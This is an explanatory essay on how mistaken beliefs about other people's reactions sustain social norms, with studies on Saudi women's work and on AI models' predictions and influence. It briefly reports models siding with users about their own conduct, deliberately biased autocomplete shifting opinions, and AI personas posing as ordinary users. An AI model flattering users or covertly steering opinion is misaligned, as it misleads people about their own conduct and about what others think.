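A sanction deters people only if they expect it, and their expectations may be wrong. The p and s in the compliance condition are therefore a person's own estimates of how likely and how painful a reaction would be. Someone whose estimates are too high may keep following a norm that nobody would enforce. An AI system that raises these estimates could support a norm without criticizing anyone or refusing anything.

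### Norms that rest on a mistake about other people

In pluralistic ignorance, people misjudge what others approve of, as the Oregon landlords did. People can also misjudge what others would do to someone who broke a norm.

Suppose an employee would gain $6 worth of rest by ignoring work emails in the evening, and would pay $20 to avoid a colleague's reproach. The employee thinks there is an 80% chance that colleagues reproach people for ignoring emails half of the time, and a 20% chance that they never do. The expected sanction is 0.8 × 0.5 × $20, or $8, which is more than the $6 gain, so the employee keeps answering. In fact, no colleague would object, but the employees don't find this out as long as everyone answers.

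If the employee saw a colleague ignore an email without being reproached, the expected sanction would drop to about $6.70. A second case would lower it to $5, and the employee would stop answering. The norm could last for years after people stopped supporting and enforcing it, then end after a few visible breaches. It would last longer if people took silence for disapproval.

Honor norms in the southern United States may partly rest on mistakes like this. *U.S. Southern and Northern Differences In Perceptions of Norms about Aggression* (Vandello, Cohen and Ransom, 2008) found that southern men were especially likely to overestimate how aggressive their peers were. When they witnessed a conflict, they were also more likely than northern men to think that others were encouraging aggression, but the study found no evidence that southerners encouraged it more. The paper suggests that these perceptions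 help sustain the norm, along with any values southerners have internalized.

In *Men's Misperceptions About the Acceptability and Attractiveness of Aggression*, Vandello, Ransom and colleagues (2009) found that men, but not women, overestimated how much their peers would disapprove of someone who did not respond aggressively to an affront. An honor code can therefore seem more strictly enforced than it is, though people may still enforce it to some extent, as Hamilton expected the public to do.

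### Correcting men's beliefs in Saudi Arabia

Husbands in Saudi Arabia commonly make the final decision on whether their wives take a job. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) tested whether these men misjudge each other's views on this, and what happens when they learn the truth. The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh for sessions of 30 people from the same area. On average, each man knew about half of the others in his session.

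In an anonymous survey, 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three-quarters underestimated how many others in their session had agreed, although they had a financial incentive to guess correctly. The researchers told a random half of the men the true number. Each man then chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app.

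Of the men who learned the true number, 32% chose the app, compared with 23% of those who did not. The difference came from men who had underestimated the support for women working. Among them, about 33% of the informed men chose the app, compared with 21% of the others. Three to five months later, about 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives. The informed men also still gave higher estimates than the other men of how many neighbors supported women working. The husbands reported the job applications, and the sample was too small to show whether more wives actually found work. About two-thirds of the informed men still chose the gift card, so their beliefs about other men were probably not the only obstacle.

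The men might have exaggerated their support to please the researchers. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues ran a national survey in which some men reported only how many statements on a list they agreed with, which hid their view of any single statement. This method put support at 80%, close to the 82% who agreed when asked directly. The mistake may persist because some men rarely discuss the subject with friends and relatives. In another survey, these men badly misjudged their friends' and relatives' views, while men who often discussed it made only small errors.

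A private message to the women themselves also had an effect. A survey company offered about 300 women a choice between interviewing people by phone from home and doing so in shopping malls for 20% more pay. It told a randomly chosen group of them that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home. This raised the share who chose the malls from 18% to about 33%.

A later survey of students in Riyadh, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women working. But it found markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family. People can therefore misjudge each other's views on one question without making the same mistake on a closely related one.

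### How AI models predict reactions to a breach

An AI assistant can tell users how others would react to something they plan to do. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions with NormReact, 450 scenarios in which someone breaks an everyday norm. Each of 871 people in the United States judged three scenarios, choosing what observers would do and what they should do. The options included doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the person and telling an authority.

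| Observer | Does nothing | Confronts the offender |
|---|---|---|
| Family member or close friend | 22% | 35% |
| Coworker, acquaintance or distant friend | 38% | 12.5% |
| Stranger | 60% | 8% |

People expected strangers to stay out of it most of the time when someone broke a norm. Six AI models predicted more sanctions than people did, especially gossip and verbal confrontation. Open models, which anyone can download, made the largest error. They overpredicted gossip by coworkers and acquaintances by up to 66%. When Rai and colleagues asked what observers should do instead of what they would do, the models shifted from gossip to verbal confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

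The three closed models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did better in some respects. They and one open model, GPT-OSS, shifted toward predicting that strangers would do nothing. The closed models also came fairly close to people's estimates of how often offenders would feel shame and guilt, whereas the open models overestimated it. But the closed models overpredicted contempt from strangers and acquaintances by up to 18%.

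The people in this study were also guessing how strictly others enforce norms. Rai and colleagues note that people often overestimate this, so the models may be even further from what observers do. The 450 scenarios came from Reddit and only Americans judged them, so the errors may differ elsewhere.

Models are much better at predicting what people consider appropriate. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 555 Americans to rate behaviors such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. GPT-4.5 predicted the average ratings more accurately than any participant's own ratings did. Three later models beat between 96% and 98.7% of participants. The comparison favored the models, because they had to predict the average while people gave their own opinions.

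Even these models made mistakes, and different models tended to make the same ones. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.7 on a scale from 0 to 9, while people rated it 6.4. A user who checks one assistant's answer against another's may therefore get the same wrong answer from both.

### From a prediction to an imagined sanction

If users believe the harsher predictions, a norm could gain support without anyone enforcing it:

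1. A user who is thinking of breaking a norm asks an assistant how other people would react.
2. The assistant predicts more gossip or confrontation than would really occur.
3. The user comes to expect a more likely or more painful sanction, so p or s rises in the user's mind.
4. If the expected sanction now outweighs the gain, the user follows the norm.
5. Because the user never breaks it, nothing happens that could correct the belief. Other people see the user comply and may conclude that the norm has wide support.

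In the email example, suppose an assistant warns that colleagues would object, and the warning doubles the employee's odds that colleagues reproach people who ignore emails. The expected sanction rises from $8 to about $8.90. An employee who would gain $8.50 by ignoring emails would now answer them. The employee who would gain $6 was already answering, but would now stop after seeing three unpunished breaches instead of two.

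Rai and colleagues call the possible result "AI-mediated pluralistic ignorance", but they did not test it on users. The first step is uncertain because people may seldom ask such questions. The third is uncertain because people usually know their own colleagues better than an assistant does, though they may believe the assistant more readily about strangers or a new workplace.

The second step may also fail when the user is the one breaking the norm. NormReact asked models about other people, but the models that Cheng and colleagues tested often sided with users who described their own conduct. Such reassurance might lead users to expect less disapproval than they would meet. The same model could therefore overstate the sanctions that other people face and understate those that its user faces.

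Harsh advice could also lead users to impose real sanctions. If someone asks what to do about a coworker who took credit for another person's work, and the assistant recommends confrontation, the user may confront the coworker. Others at work would then be right to expect a reaction if they took credit for someone else's work.

### Framing and the appearance of agreement

An AI system can influence opinions without predicting how anyone will react. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a study, published in Science Advances in March 2026, that tested this in two experiments with more than 2,500 people. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions from an AI that the researchers had deliberately biased. If someone typed "In my view", for example,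 the AI might complete the sentence with an argument against the death penalty.

Participants then rated their position from 1 to 5. Those who had seen the biased suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those who hadn't. The shift also appeared among people who had accepted none of the suggestions, so reading them may be enough to change someone's position. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions considered them reasonable and balanced. A warning that the AI could make mistakes did not prevent the shift.

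The experiments measured people's own opinions, not their beliefs about others' opinions. A change in people's own opinions would mainly affect the guilt term in the compliance condition. But if many people write with the same assistant, their readers will also get a distorted picture of public opinion.

Tsirtsis and colleagues describe this distortion with a simple formula. If x is a writer's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, readers of the AI-edited post perceive

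mx + (1 − m)ν

where ν is the opinion that the AI leaves unchanged and m is how much of the writer's own position survives. Suppose ν is 0.9 and m is 0.8. Two writers with opinions of 0.2 and 0.8 then seem to hold opinions of 0.34 and 0.82. Their average appears to rise from 0.5 to 0.58, and they also seem to agree more than they do.

Platforms can also influence how readers see other people's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined a feature on X that uses the AI model Grok to explain posts. On abortion, the context Grok supplied agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice posts. The researchers traced this to one of X's guidelines for the model, so a company could create or remove such a slant by editing a sentence.

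Chatbots may also underrepresent minority views when they answer for a group. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, had GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 answer survey questions on abortion and immigration as people with particular backgrounds would. The models gave the group's most common opinion too often. One explanation is that training rewards correct guesses. If 60% of a group holds one view and 40% holds another, a model that always gives the majority view is right 60% of the time, but it makes the group look unanimous. A model that gives each view as often as people hold it is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

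Someone could also create false agreement on purpose. The Max Planck Society's *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy* reports researchers' warning that coordinated AI personas could pose as ordinary users and make a view seem widely shared. A reader would then count one operator's opinion hundreds of times.

If AI agents take part in a group, the norm they promote may become the group's actual norm. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had people and AI agents repeatedly describe an abstract shape to randomly chosen partners and try to agree on a description. When agents made up 75% of the group, people moved toward the agents' wording. Descriptions based on familiar things, such as a sitting rabbit, gave way to lists of triangles and squares. People at first resisted copying partners they took for AI, but gradually conformed.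 Nearly everyone had adopted the new convention, so these people were right about what others did.

### How long a false belief can support a norm

The Saudi case suggests that such beliefs can last. In a 2010–2011 survey, 77% of Saudi men already supported women working outside the home. Men may therefore have been underestimating each other's support for years by the time Bursztyn and colleagues asked them, although the earlier survey did not measure what they thought others believed.

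Learning one number then changed some men's decisions within the same session. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) describes pluralistic ignorance as persistent but fragile, and cites political regimes that collapsed once people realized how many others opposed them. But the famous collapses are a biased sample, because few people hear about it when someone speaks out against a norm and nothing changes.

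YS also simulated the problem with groups of 20 AI agents. In each group, 16 agents had instructions to oppose a norm privately, and 4 to support it. Depending on the model, between 64% and 94% of the private opponents did not oppose the norm in public. One agent then voiced serious concerns and asked whether anyone else shared them. This led to a large rise in open opposition in 48% of the scenarios with GPT-4o, and in at most 26% with each of the other seven models.

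YS concludes that such simulations may make norms look more stable than they are among people. However, a lone objection is weaker evidence than the count the Saudi men received. The agents were also told to fit in, although most still conformed without those instructions. A planner who relied on such a simulation might wrongly decide that telling people the truth would be pointless.

A false belief about a norm may be harder to correct if it came from an AI assistant than if it arose by accident. People might read a correcting survey result once but consult the assistant every day, and it could keep repeating the mistake. But the assistant's developer can fix this with one update.

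### Whether AI is likelier to spread false beliefs or correct them

To correct pluralistic ignorance, an assistant needs to know both what people think and what they believe others think. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) tested whether models could estimate what people believe others think in 125 countries. Worldwide, 69% of people are willing to give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but people believe that only 43% are. The models were given data on each country, including how many people were actually willing to pay. Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimates of what people believed about others were off by about 5 percentage points on average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by about 15. The models were less accurate in poorer and less connected countries.

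AI could help find where people misjudge each other most. Correcting these misjudgments tends to work best there, though the evidence on corrections is mixed. But the true level of support came from a survey of nearly 130,000 people. No such survey exists for most everyday norms, so an assistant would have to guess how many people support them.

An assistant is therefore more likely to correct a false belief when it can cite a good survey, and more likely to spread one when it predicts how particular people will react. It might still help with subjects people avoid discussing, where the Saudi men made their largest mistakes. The women who received the survey company's message changed their choices without any public announcement, so a private answer from an assistant might be enough. It could also suggest asking a few colleagues instead of guessing what they think.

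Correct information can weaken useful norms as well as harmful ones. For example, an assistant might accurately tell someone who has found a wallet that strangers would probably do nothing if the finder kept the cash. A finder who would feel guilty may still return it, but one who feared only reproach may keep it.
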